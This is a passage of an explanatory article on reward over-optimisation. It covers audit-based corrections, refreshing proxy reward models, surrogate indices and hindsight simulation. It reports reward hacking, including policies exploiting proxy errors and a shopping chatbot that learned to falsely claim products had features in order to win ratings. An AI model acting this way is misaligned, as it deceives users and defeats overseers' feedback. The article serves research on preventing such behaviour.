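But the developer has to know B to choose a, and 200 audits measure B with a standard error of about 2.5 points, so she can't reliably tell whether B is one point or four. If she assumed one point and the truth was four, the tests would leave a bias of about 3.4 points, which is worse than the noise she was trying to avoid.

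On a fixed dataset, *ABC-Align* adjusts *a* and the weight on the AI-labelled examples slightly after each update, in the direction that should reduce the squared error. In on-policy training, where the outputs keep changing, it makes fresh estimates from each batch. To estimate B², it splits the human-labelled examples into two halves, measures the AI labels' error in each and multiplies the results. This avoids counting random noise as bias, as squaring a single measurement would, because the noise in the two halves is independent and cancels on average.

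Frankel and colleagues tested this on reward models built from Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model, training only the final scoring layer. They took a dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs, kept the true preference for 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and simulated an AI labeller by reversing a random share of the rest. With 1% true labels and 20% of the rest reversed, *ABC-Align* predicted 77% of held-out preferences correctly, against 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the true labels alone.

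Random reversals are mild errors, because a policy can't learn to exploit them. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real models as labellers. The models' labels differed from human labels mainly over features such as length and formatting. In these tests, 5% of the pairs kept their human labels.

| Labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Uncorrected mixture | PP-SSL | *ABC-Align* |
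|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The last row is strange because a labeller that agrees with people half the time is no better than a coin toss and should contribute little or nothing. PP-SSL gained nothing from it, but *ABC-Align* gained five points. *DeDPO* reports a similar result with labels from CLIP, an older image-and-text model, which matched people's preferences only about half the time. Corrected training with those labels scored 21.90 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 21.76 for the human labels alone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from something other than the information in the AI labels. For example, the extra terms may make the model follow a few noisy human labels less closely.

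Part of *ABC-Align*'s advantage over PP-SSL also came from PP-SSL's poorly tuned weight. In a test with 5% true labels and 10% reversals, *ABC-Align* reached about 68% and PP-SSL about 64%, but an unbiased correction with the best fixed weight reached about 67%. Allowing bias therefore accounted for only about one point of the gap, and PP-SSL's choice of weight accounted for most of it.

The advantage carried over to training whole models. With DPO on about 60,000 pairs, *ABC-Align* reached 72% accuracy using 5% true labels, while training on true labels alone reached 68% using 30%. In an on-policy test on grade-school mathematics, an answer key scored 5% to 30% of the problems and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. *ABC-Align* solved 72.1% of new problems when the key scored 5% and 75.2% when it scored 30%, about 1.5 to 2 points more than PP-SSL.

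The mathematics test is the most relevant to over-optimisation, because the policy was producing new answers that the reward model could misjudge. But the trusted scores came from an answer key, which costs almost nothing and makes few mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with inconsistent reviewers. Allowing bias is also riskier here than on a fixed dataset. Any uncorrected part of B still rewards outputs that the fast signal overrates. If the policy finds a new way to exploit that signal, B grows, and the program can increase the correction only after enough trusted scores have revealed the change.

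### Pushing against accepted errors

Moya and colleagues instead leave the verifier's rewards unchanged and add a separate correction to each update, which pushes the model away from errors the verifier accepted. They prove that the training record alone isn't enough to tell these errors from correct outputs, so the direction of the correction has to come from audits.

Let v be the change in the policy's parameters that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, and h the change that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. Subtracting a multiple of h from v would make accepted errors less likely, but it might also make correct outputs less likely. Both kinds of output get through the verifier, so they often have much in common. *Projected audit correction* therefore first removes the part of h that points along v. What remains, h⊥, is at right angles to v, and the update becomes

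v − λ × h⊥

where λ sets the strength of the push. To first order, moving at right angles to v doesn't change the acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects correct work, every accepted output is either correct or an accepted error. Any probability that the push takes from accepted errors must then go to correct outputs.

A policy with two parameters shows the difference between subtracting h and subtracting h⊥. Suppose v = (3, 0) and h = (1, 1). Since v is the sum of the directions for correct outputs and accepted errors, the direction for correct outputs is (2, −1). Without a correction, the probability of accepted errors grows at a rate of 3 and that of correct outputs at 6. Subtracting 4h changes these rates to −5 and +2, so accepted errors decline but overall acceptance also falls. Subtracting 4h⊥, which is (0, 4), changes them to −1 and +10, so accepted errors decline while overall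 acceptance still grows at 9, the same rate as without a correction.

The push must be strong enough to overcome the verifier's own pressure towards errors. Accepted errors become less likely when

λ × |h⊥|² > h·v

In the example, this requires λ to be greater than 3. If h points exactly along v, h⊥ is zero and no value of λ helps.

The theorem assumes that the probabilities change smoothly, that correct outputs and accepted errors both remain possible, and that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share q of accepted outputs that are wrong satisfies

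q at time t ≤ e^(−λκt) × (initial q) + (D ÷ 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here κ measures how effective the correction is, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors. Suppose q starts at 50%, λκ is 2 and D is 1. After one unit of training time, q is at most about 18%, and this bound then falls towards 12.5%. Doubling λ halves the final bound. These guarantees assume smooth, idealised training with exact updates, whereas actual training takes finite steps and estimates v and h from samples.

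Auditing every accepted output would defeat the purpose of sampling, so Moya and colleagues also show how to estimate h from partial audits. Each accepted output has a known chance of being audited, and the program divides the contribution of each error found by that chance. The estimate is right on average but noisy, for the same reason as the score of −99, so a single update may even push in the wrong direction.

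The first tests of the correction used small simulated policies. With full auditing, accepted errors fell and correct outputs rose throughout. Without the projection, the same audits initially reduced both accepted errors and correct outputs. Another test used a small neural network and a set of audited outputs that stayed fixed during training. Accepted errors were still common at the end when the set covered only a small share of them, but wider coverage reduced them almost to zero.

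The language-model test used the digit-replacement task, on which only 2.2% of Qwen2-0.5B's answers were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited, and 95.2% were correct when a random quarter of the accepted answers were audited.

This is a large effect, but the task was artificial and suited the method. A program could determine the right answer every time, so the audits contained no mistakes. Before reinforcement learning, the team had also trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct answers, so the model already had good behaviour to reinforce. A real coding agent may produce very few changes that maintainers would accept, and its accepted errors may have little in common.

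Having experts audit 25% of outputs would also cost far more than most developers could afford. At 1%, each audited error would have a weight of 100 instead of 4, and the random error in the estimate of h would be about five times as large for the same number of outputs. Restoring the original precision would take 25 times as many outputs per update, and therefore the same number of audits as before.

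## How can the fast signal be kept accurate as the model changes?

The corrections described so far adjust the scores or the updates but leave the fast signal unchanged. A developer can also use audits to retrain the signal itself. She trains the policy against the proxy for a while, stops before the proxy misleads it badly, and audits a sample of the policy's current outputs. She then updates the proxy with the new verdicts and resumes training, repeating the cycle for as long as the policy keeps changing.

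When audits happen matters because training changes which mistakes are common. Suppose a reward model overrates a trick that appears in one output in 1,000. If the developer audits 200 outputs before training, there is only an 18% chance that any contain the trick. If training then makes the trick 100 times as common, another 200 audits will include about 20 examples. But by then the policy has learned the trick, and removing it may be difficult.

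### From one-off queries to weekly updates

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in 2017, in experiments where people chose between short clips of an agent's behaviour. Normally, people compared clips throughout training, and the reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far. In another version, people made every comparison at the beginning. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis-like game, the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained agent loses most of its points, so the early clips probably contained many examples of losing and few of scoring.

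The team still collected comparisons fastest at the start. For the Atari games, it gathered 500 comparisons from an untrained agent, then halved the collection rate each time the length of training doubled. Each doubling therefore received about the same number of new comparisons. This produced a usable reward model early and still covered behaviour that appeared later. Contractors took three to five seconds to answer a typical query, so waiting for answers was not a serious obstacle.

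*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic applied the same idea to a language-model assistant. The reward models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. In one test, the team split its data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores.

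The team therefore had crowdworkers compare responses from its best current policy. It mixed these comparisons with the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated this roughly every week. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so the team deployed several versions at once to keep the new data diverse.

A controlled experiment tested whether the source of the comparisons mattered or only their number. One policy used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used the same number, split evenly among responses from early models, responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and responses from refreshed policies. All other settings were the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The mixture contained better responses as well as more recent ones, so the experiment doesn't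 separate the effect of quality from that of recency.

Better responses were also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy for the early models, 70% for the selected responses and 67% for the refreshed policies. Refreshing a reward model can only bring it closer to the judgments of the people who supply the new data. If they are in a hurry, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators were, the data will include their mistakes.

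### A test with scarce expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied the case where experts can judge the outputs but have time for only a few. They used two tasks with no answer key:

- Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on given topics. The expert was Claude Opus 4.1.
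- Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. The expert was Claude Opus 4.5.

The stronger models stood in for human experts. They wrote a detailed critique of each output and scored it out of 100. The proxy was a second copy of the model in training, which graded outputs much more cheaply but less well. To measure success, Ye and Benton used

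share of the gap recovered = (final expert score − starting score) ÷ (best score − starting score)

The best score came from training directly on the expert's scores, on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Recovering 80% of the gap for stories therefore means a gain of about 31 points.

Ye and Benton tried two ways of updating the proxy. The first changed only its grading instructions. The expert model read ten outputs with both models' grades, then wrote a rubric meant to bring the proxy's grades closer to its own. For stories, the program generated 20 rubrics, measured how closely the grades from each matched the expert's on 800 outputs, and averaged the grades from the best three.

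In these runs, the expert scored 100 outputs after every 50 training steps. If the expert's average score had fallen by at least one standard deviation since the last check, training stopped and the program refreshed the rubrics. Most of the expert budget went to these checks and to choosing between rubrics. The stopping rule compares each average only with the previous one, so a slow decline could continue for a long time without triggering it.

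The second approach changed the proxy's parameters, fine-tuning it to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, first on outputs from the starting model and then on fresh outputs at fixed intervals. These proxies withstood optimisation better, so the runs had no stopping rule. The table gives the share of the gap recovered and, where available, the reduction in expert samples compared with training directly on the expert's scores.

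| Proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grading instructions, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Refreshed rubrics | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rubrics helped with stories, but refreshing them later in training added little. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain instructions. Giving the proxy five complete examples of the expert's grading mostly did not help, although separate examples for each story topic also recovered about 35% of the gap. Ye and Benton suggest that once the policy has been optimised against a proxy, the proxy's judgement becomes harder to adjust through its instructions.

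Fine-tuning worked much better but needed more data at the start, because a small initial batch made the story proxy agree less with the expert than it had before any fine-tuning. The smallest story run began with 3,000 expert critiques and added 1,500 every 500 steps, which comes to 7,500 with three refreshes. If each critique took a human expert two hours, the total would be 15,000 hours, or seven and a half years of one person's work. The proxy greatly reduces the expert time needed, but the amount that remains is still large.

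The evidence is also limited. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and results varied considerably between runs with the same data but different random seeds, though less than they varied between methods. They used two tasks and no human experts. The same expert model supplied the training verdicts and measured the result, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's preferences in stories would count as a success.

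### What the written critiques contributed

Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, using as many samples as in the largest story run. Each refresh brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but each time the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps. The proxy trained on full critiques lasted much longer.

A critique may make a proxy more robust because it explains the score. A story could score 40 for many reasons, including being too short, and a critique that identifies an incoherent ending as the problem rules most of them out. In another version of the experiment, the proxy received the critiques but not the scores during training, and the policy still recovered about 80% of the gap, matching the result with scores included for the same amount of data.

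However, the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the text, because the score-only proxy produced a number directly while the others wrote out their reasoning before grading. That reasoning may explain some of the extra robustness. Still, recording the reason for a rejection may add little work to the audit, since a maintainer who rejects a change has usually worked out why.

Ye and Benton found that the method of choosing which outputs to show the proxy made no measurable difference to its agreement with the expert. They compared random selection with choosing the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and with choosing those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Two prompts made from the same examples often differed in agreement by more than the average difference between selection methods. They tested this only with prompts, which can hold five to ten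 examples, so the result may not apply to fine-tuning on thousands.

### Predicting whether a proxy will help

Before training on a proxy, a developer wants to know whether it will raise the expert's scores. Ye and Benton derive an estimate from the relation between proxy and expert advantages, where an output's advantage is its score relative to other outputs for the same prompt.

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces output y, and E(y) the expert's score for it. The average expert score is the sum of π(y) × E(y) over all possible outputs. A training step changes the probabilities but not the expert's opinion of any output, so

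change in average expert score = sum of (change in π(y)) × E(y)

Now assume that the step raises or lowers each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage A(y):

change in π(y) ≈ η × π(y) × A(y)

where η is a small step size. Substituting this into the first equation gives

change in average expert score ≈ η × average of (A × E)

The average is over outputs from the current policy. Proxy advantages average zero for each prompt, so subtracting the expert's mean score from every E(y) doesn't change the result. E can therefore be replaced by the expert advantage, and

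change in average expert score ≈ η × correlation × (standard deviation of proxy advantages) × (standard deviation of expert advantages)

The expert's average score should rise when the proxy's advantages correlate positively with the expert's scores, and fall when the correlation is negative. Suppose a policy produces four stories with equal probability. The proxy gives the first two an advantage of +1 and the others −1, and the expert scores them 80, 60, 50 and 50. The average product of advantage and score is 10, so a step with η = 0.1 raises the expert's average by one point, from 60 to 61. If the expert instead scores the second story 10, the average product is −2.5, and the same step lowers the expert's average by a quarter of a point.

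The correlation was useful for comparing proxies made in similar ways. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. Measuring the correlation cleanly took on the order of 1,000 samples, which is a large number to audit.

The estimate was much less reliable as a forecast. Ye and Benton also calculated a more direct version, which compares the actual change in the policy's parameters with the change that would raise the expert's score fastest. This version overwhelmingly predicted improvement, even while the expert's score was falling. Around step 560 of one run, it correctly predicted a fall but greatly underestimated its size.

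Stories seem to improve gradually, but their scores can collapse suddenly if they become incoherent, contain invented facts or run too long. The derivation also assumes that each output's probability changes independently, whereas a change to a neural network affects many similar outputs at once. It describes only one small step, but the outputs the policy produces change over hundreds of steps.

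### Continuing or starting again

Ye and Benton watched for over-optimisation because they found it hard to reverse. Updating the proxy changes the scores of future outputs, but the policy still starts the next round with the bad behaviour it has already learned. If the policy has stopped producing good outputs, the new proxy can't reinforce them.

They therefore returned to the starting model and trained it again with proxies from different stages of the fine-tuned story runs. The second and third proxies recovered the whole gap, but the first, which had learned only from the starting model's outputs, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on outputs close to the starting model's, so a test on the starting model's outputs would not have shown which proxy was better. After several hundred steps of training, the later proxies agreed with the expert more than the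 first did. They had also seen more data, which may explain some of their advantage.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this choice over four rounds. The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters and, like those of Gao and colleagues, replaced human judges with a larger "gold" reward model. In the first round, the gold model's score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that divergence. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round.

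Training each new reward model on all the comparisons from every round worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, worked less well. Averaging several reward models also worked less well than training on all the comparisons, although the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold score never rose above zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a point between the old and new policies led to steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most could not recover.

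Restarting also wastes earlier training and limits how far the policy can improve. It isn't always necessary, since Ye and Benton's fine-tuned runs continued from the latest policy and still recovered most or all of the gap. Continuing seems reasonable while audited quality is rising. Once it has fallen, the developer should probably go back to a version from before the decline.

### When refreshing goes wrong

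Repeated updates create a loop because the policy generates the data that later trains its own reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can lead to *alignment collapse*. Training moves the policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but only after the policy has moved. The policy can then shift to another kind of output that the reward model doesn't yet score accurately, and this cycle can repeat. In the worst case, retraining on outputs that exploit the reward model's errors reinforces those errors.

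Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed during each round. Gauthier and colleagues instead describe the process as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. A policy that took the response into account would maximise its proxy score plus a "steering" term, which measures how each output would change the reward model's later scores. Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an approximation of this term:

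corrected score = proxy score − γ × sensitivity × (proxy score − true value)

Here γ sets the strength of the correction, and sensitivity measures how far retraining on an output would move that output's score. Suppose γ × sensitivity is 0.5. A trick with a proxy score of 5 and a true value of 2 gets a corrected score of 3.5. A sound output with a proxy score of 3 and a true value of 4.5 gets 3.75, so the correction moves it above the trick.

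The exact steering term favours any output that would lead the reward model to give the policy higher scores later, even if those scores are inaccurate. The approximation keeps only the effect on the output's own score, which a correct verdict makes more accurate. If the policy could also mislead the reviewers, taking their future verdicts into account might make this problem worse.

The correction also requires the true value of every output it adjusts, which a developer with few audits lacks. Gauthier and colleagues therefore offer a second version that compares the current reward model with the previous one. If the last update lowered an output's score, this version lowers it further, on the assumption that it is still too high.

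They first tested the remedy in a simulation with a known true value and a small neural network as the reward model. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the best solution and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Two simpler changes also worked. Using a larger reward model largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all the old training data let ordinary training come close to the best solution. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not always work. The benefit of keeping old data supports Wolf and colleagues' recommendation to pool data across rounds. It may also help explain why refreshing the rubrics made so little difference in Ye and Benton's work, since written instructions based on ten examples can't hold much of what earlier rounds revealed.

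The second test trained Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, for 500 rounds. In each round the policy wrote eight responses and learned from the one with the highest score. Another language model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, it rated the version corrected with true values above the ordinary one 63% of the time. The version corrected without true values beat the ordinary one 55% of the time, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

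These results are modest evidence for the remedy. The stronger version received a trusted verdict on all eight responses in each round, while ordinary training needed one only for the chosen response. A developer who could collect eight times as many verdicts might do better by using them directly. The "true value" was also crude because it depended on the probability that a frozen copy of the same small model assigned to each response. Each method had only one training run, and the team trained only the reward model's last layer, which limited how much it could learn from new data. The mathematics relies on the reward model always having a single best fit, but the condition behind this assumption failed at every point tested numerically in the simulation.

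### How often to refresh

Updating the proxy often gives the policy less time to exploit each version. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several update schedules at Google DeepMind, using a 9-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model, trained on real human choices, simulated human comparisons of responses.

One method collected all its comparisons from the starting model. Another refreshed the reward model after every 25,600 comparisons and retrained the policy from the beginning. A third updated both after every batch of 64. The fourth and most efficient method also updated after every batch, but it estimated how uncertain the reward model was and used the estimate to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched the results the first method got with 200,000.

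Earlier versions of continuous updating improved for a while and then deteriorated sharply. Asghari and colleagues avoided this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly favours the responses the policy has already produced. They also project that their method would need a thousand times fewer comparisons than the first method at a scale of a million comparisons. That projection goes far beyond their data, and the simulator that supplied the comparisons also judged the final policies.

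Asghari and colleagues succeeded in using uncertainty to choose pairs of responses for thousands of comparisons. Ye and Benton, who found that selection didn't help, were choosing a handful of examples for a prompt, so the two results may not conflict. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that choosing the clips on which several reward models disagreed sometimes worked worse than choosing at random. The benefit of selection therefore seems to depend on the task and on how good the uncertainty estimate is.

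Updating after every 64 comparisons also requires quick verdicts. A run of 20,000 comparisons contains about 313 such batches, so at one day per batch it would last more than ten months. Refreshing after every 25,600 comparisons would divide a run of 200,000 into about eight rounds, which a developer could complete in two months if each round's verdicts arrived within a week. If the true outcomes for each round took a year to arrive, the run would take eight years.

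## What can be done when the true outcome arrives months later?

A developer can't refresh a proxy every week if the outcome she wants to measure hasn't happened yet. If an assistant advises someone to change careers, forecasts an election or wins a new subscriber, months will pass before anyone knows whether the advice helped, the forecast came true or the subscriber stayed satisfied.

The general remedy is to use old cases whose outcomes are already known to fit a model that predicts the late outcome from early signs, such as how often a user returned in the first week. The developer then scores new outputs by their predicted outcome. This prediction is still a proxy, but the weight given to each early sign is based on past outcomes. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, such a model might have shown how well a thumbs-up predicts a user's satisfaction months later.

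### The surrogate index

Economists face the same delay when they want to know whether a training course raises people's earnings over a decade. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of records. One comes from an experiment and shows who received the treatment (the change under test) and what the early signs were, but not the late outcome. The other shows early signs and late outcomes for other people, but not who was treated. The second set supplies the prediction:

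surrogate index = expected late outcome, given a person's early signs and background

The estimated effect of the treatment is the difference it makes to the average index. If the treatment is random and the prediction is a weighted sum of early signs, this becomes

effect on late outcome = sum over early signs of (weight of the sign × effect of the treatment on the sign)

Suppose a company tests a new version of its assistant and wants to know how it will affect renewals after a year. In past records, each extra day of use in the first month is associated with a renewal rate 2 percentage points higher, and each complaint with a rate 10 points lower. The new version adds 1.5 days of use and 0.2 complaints per user, so the estimated effect is 2 × 1.5 − 10 × 0.2 = 1 percentage point, compared with 3 points if the company had looked only at usage.

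The method needs a fair experiment and two other conditions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the outcome only through the early signs. Once we know a person's early signs and background, learning whether she received the treatment shouldn't improve our prediction of the outcome. *Comparability* means that the same early signs predict the same outcome in both sets of records.

Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. An index based on clicks would therefore overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks without creating interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index should reduce the error. A policy under training resembles the clickbait advertiser, because training reinforces whatever raises its score.

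### A test on nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial gave 4,405 people access to the programme and withheld it from 1,040 others. Over the next nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

The team set aside the late outcomes from Riverside and fitted the index to 13,725 people in three other places. They then estimated the nine-year effect from different amounts of early data. The "naive" estimate assumes that the average effect so far will last.

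| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the naive estimate after six quarters was almost twice the true effect. The index at that point was only 0.3 points off, seven and a half years before the full outcome was available. But the index was far too low after one quarter, and only the late outcomes showed that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a shared library of indices that have matched late outcomes in several studies.

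The six-quarter index had a standard error of 0.6 points, against 1.2 for the direct nine-year estimate. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the late outcome that the early signs don't predict. But its standard error doesn't include bias from failed conditions, and one condition did fail. Surrogacy passed its test at six quarters, but people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less over the nine years than people elsewhere with the same early signs and background.

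The estimate could still be accurate despite this, because a gap of the same size in the treated and untreated groups cancels when we subtract one group's average from the other's. A gap that varied with the early signs might not cancel. The six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points if we don't assume surrogacy, and any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points if we don't assume comparability. In both cases, the data alone don't show whether the programme helped or harmed.

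*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of data with 63-day results in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but two methods can agree often if most changes have no clear effect. The index would have identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial after 63 days.

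*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained a decision policy on the index. After the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo.

### When the early sign improves and the outcome gets worse

Doctors once regarded ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, as an early sign of cardiac death. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die, and a drug that reduced arrhythmias won approval. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested such drugs on more than 1,700 heart attack survivors between 1986 and 1989. The researchers expected fewer deaths, but the drugs increased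 them.

Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment improves an early sign that is associated with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. Suppose, for example, that 8% of patients with arrhythmias die within a year, compared with 2% of those without, and that a drug cuts the share of patients with arrhythmias from 50% to 20%. Based on past records, we would expect the death rate to fall from 5% to 3.2%. But if the drug also adds four percentage points to every patient's risk in some other way, the death rate rises to 7.2%.

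According to *Informed decision-making*, the statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter standard than correlation in 1989, requiring that a valid test for an effect on the early sign also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. His main criterion, which Athey and colleagues use as their surrogacy condition, is that the sign must capture all of the outcome's dependence on the treatment. The sign in the drug example fails this criterion, because among patients without arrhythmias, 6% of those who take the drug die, compared with 2% of those who don't.

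The paradox can also arise when the early sign and the outcome share a cause. A badly scarred heart might produce arrhythmias and also make death more likely. A drug that suppressed the arrhythmias would leave the scar, so if the drug were even mildly harmful, it could raise deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that randomising the drug doesn't solve this, because the trial doesn't randomise the arrhythmias. Similarly, committed users of an online service may both chat more and keep their subscriptions, but making its assistant more talkative won't make anyone more committed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that engagement can rise in this way while retention falls.

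*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- a better early sign goes with a better outcome;
- the treatment makes high values of the sign at least as common at every level, not just on average; and
- among people with the same early sign, the treated do at least as well as the untreated.

Early data can settle only the second condition. Records of past cases can support the first, but the third requires late outcomes for people who received this particular treatment. A drug company can run one long trial and then sell the same drug for decades, but a developer changes her policy with every update and selects the updates that raise the predicted outcome. The index has to stay accurate for every new behaviour the policy might learn, so she needs to keep collecting late outcomes and comparing them with the predictions.

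### Updating a prediction as the outcome unfolds

Waiting for the complete outcome wastes information that arrives earlier. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses this information as it arrives. The method was tested on podcast recommendations at Spotify, where the aim was to find new shows that people keep listening to. The reward for a recommendation is the number of days on which the user returns to the show over the next 59 days, so the full reward takes two months to measure.

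A "bandit" algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it has to learn, as in the advertising example used earlier to explain regret. The program here starts with a belief about each new show, which it takes from the records of older shows. When listeners' activity comes in, it revises that belief. The full method handles all 59 days together, but with a single early measurement the rule is

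new estimate = old estimate + C ÷ (V + N ÷ m) × (early activity − expected early activity)

Here C is the covariance between early activity and the full reward across older shows, V is the variance of early activity between shows, N is its variance between listeners to the same show, and m is the number of listeners observed.

Suppose older shows average 3.4 days of listening, one of them in the first week, and that C is 0.4, V is 0.09 and N is 1.35. If 15 listeners to a new show average 1.3 days in the first week, the estimate for that show rises from 3.4 days to about 4.1. With 1,500 listeners and the same average, it would rise to about 4.7, because chance would explain less of the difference. Even a million listeners in the first week wouldn't remove all the uncertainty, because some shows lose their audience later.

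To choose a recommendation, the program draws at random from its probability distribution for each show's value and picks the show with the highest draw, a method called *Thompson sampling*. A show with a mediocre but very uncertain estimate sometimes gets the highest draw, so the program keeps testing it. As evidence accumulates, the draws vary less and the program picks the best shows more often.

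McDonald and colleagues learned the starting beliefs from 200 shows and tested the method on 200 newer ones. Given enough listeners, eight days of data explained half the variation in the shows' true averages, and a month explained 95%. The team then simulated 180 days of recommendations from logged data and compared the method with three alternatives that also used Thompson sampling:

- A program that waited for complete rewards chose blindly for the first two months.
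- A program that looked only at whether listeners returned on the second day did about as well as the new method for a month. It then stopped improving, because it had settled on a few shows that were not the best.
- An "oracle" that received all 59 days of activity immediately did best, as expected.

The new method ended up closer to the oracle than to the other two. It also beat those two when the team replaced one of 60 shows every day, so that there was always a new show to learn about.

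Early data helped so much partly because the reward is a sum of daily activity, so the first week's listening is part of the outcome. A career adviser doesn't get to see part of the outcome early. The podcasts also stayed the same while the program learned about them, whereas a policy in training can change its outputs to get higher predictions. But the method has an important safeguard that a fixed index lacks, because complete rewards eventually replace the predictions. A show that starts well and then loses its audience can't keep its high estimate for long.

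### Judging after simulated consequences

When a user rates advice at the end of a conversation, she is predicting how well it will turn out. The assistant has just influenced that prediction, so it can earn a high rating by making her too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback, a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*.

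The main experiments used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and usually wants the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot is given the features of three options, and the customer has to ask about them. The customer then buys one or leaves. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose which of two shops had given better service. In ordinary training, it compared the shops right after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it was first told whether the product it had bought met the requirement.

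Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer really did:

- leaving without buying scores 0;
- buying an unsuitable product scores −1; and
- buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

A chatbot built on Llama-2-7B and trained on immediate feedback reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on feedback given with hindsight led to a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher true utility of 0.18.

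The human study tested finished chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Two hundred people each took part in one of ten shopping scenarios, half with each version. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the team used these returns to measure regret.

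| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

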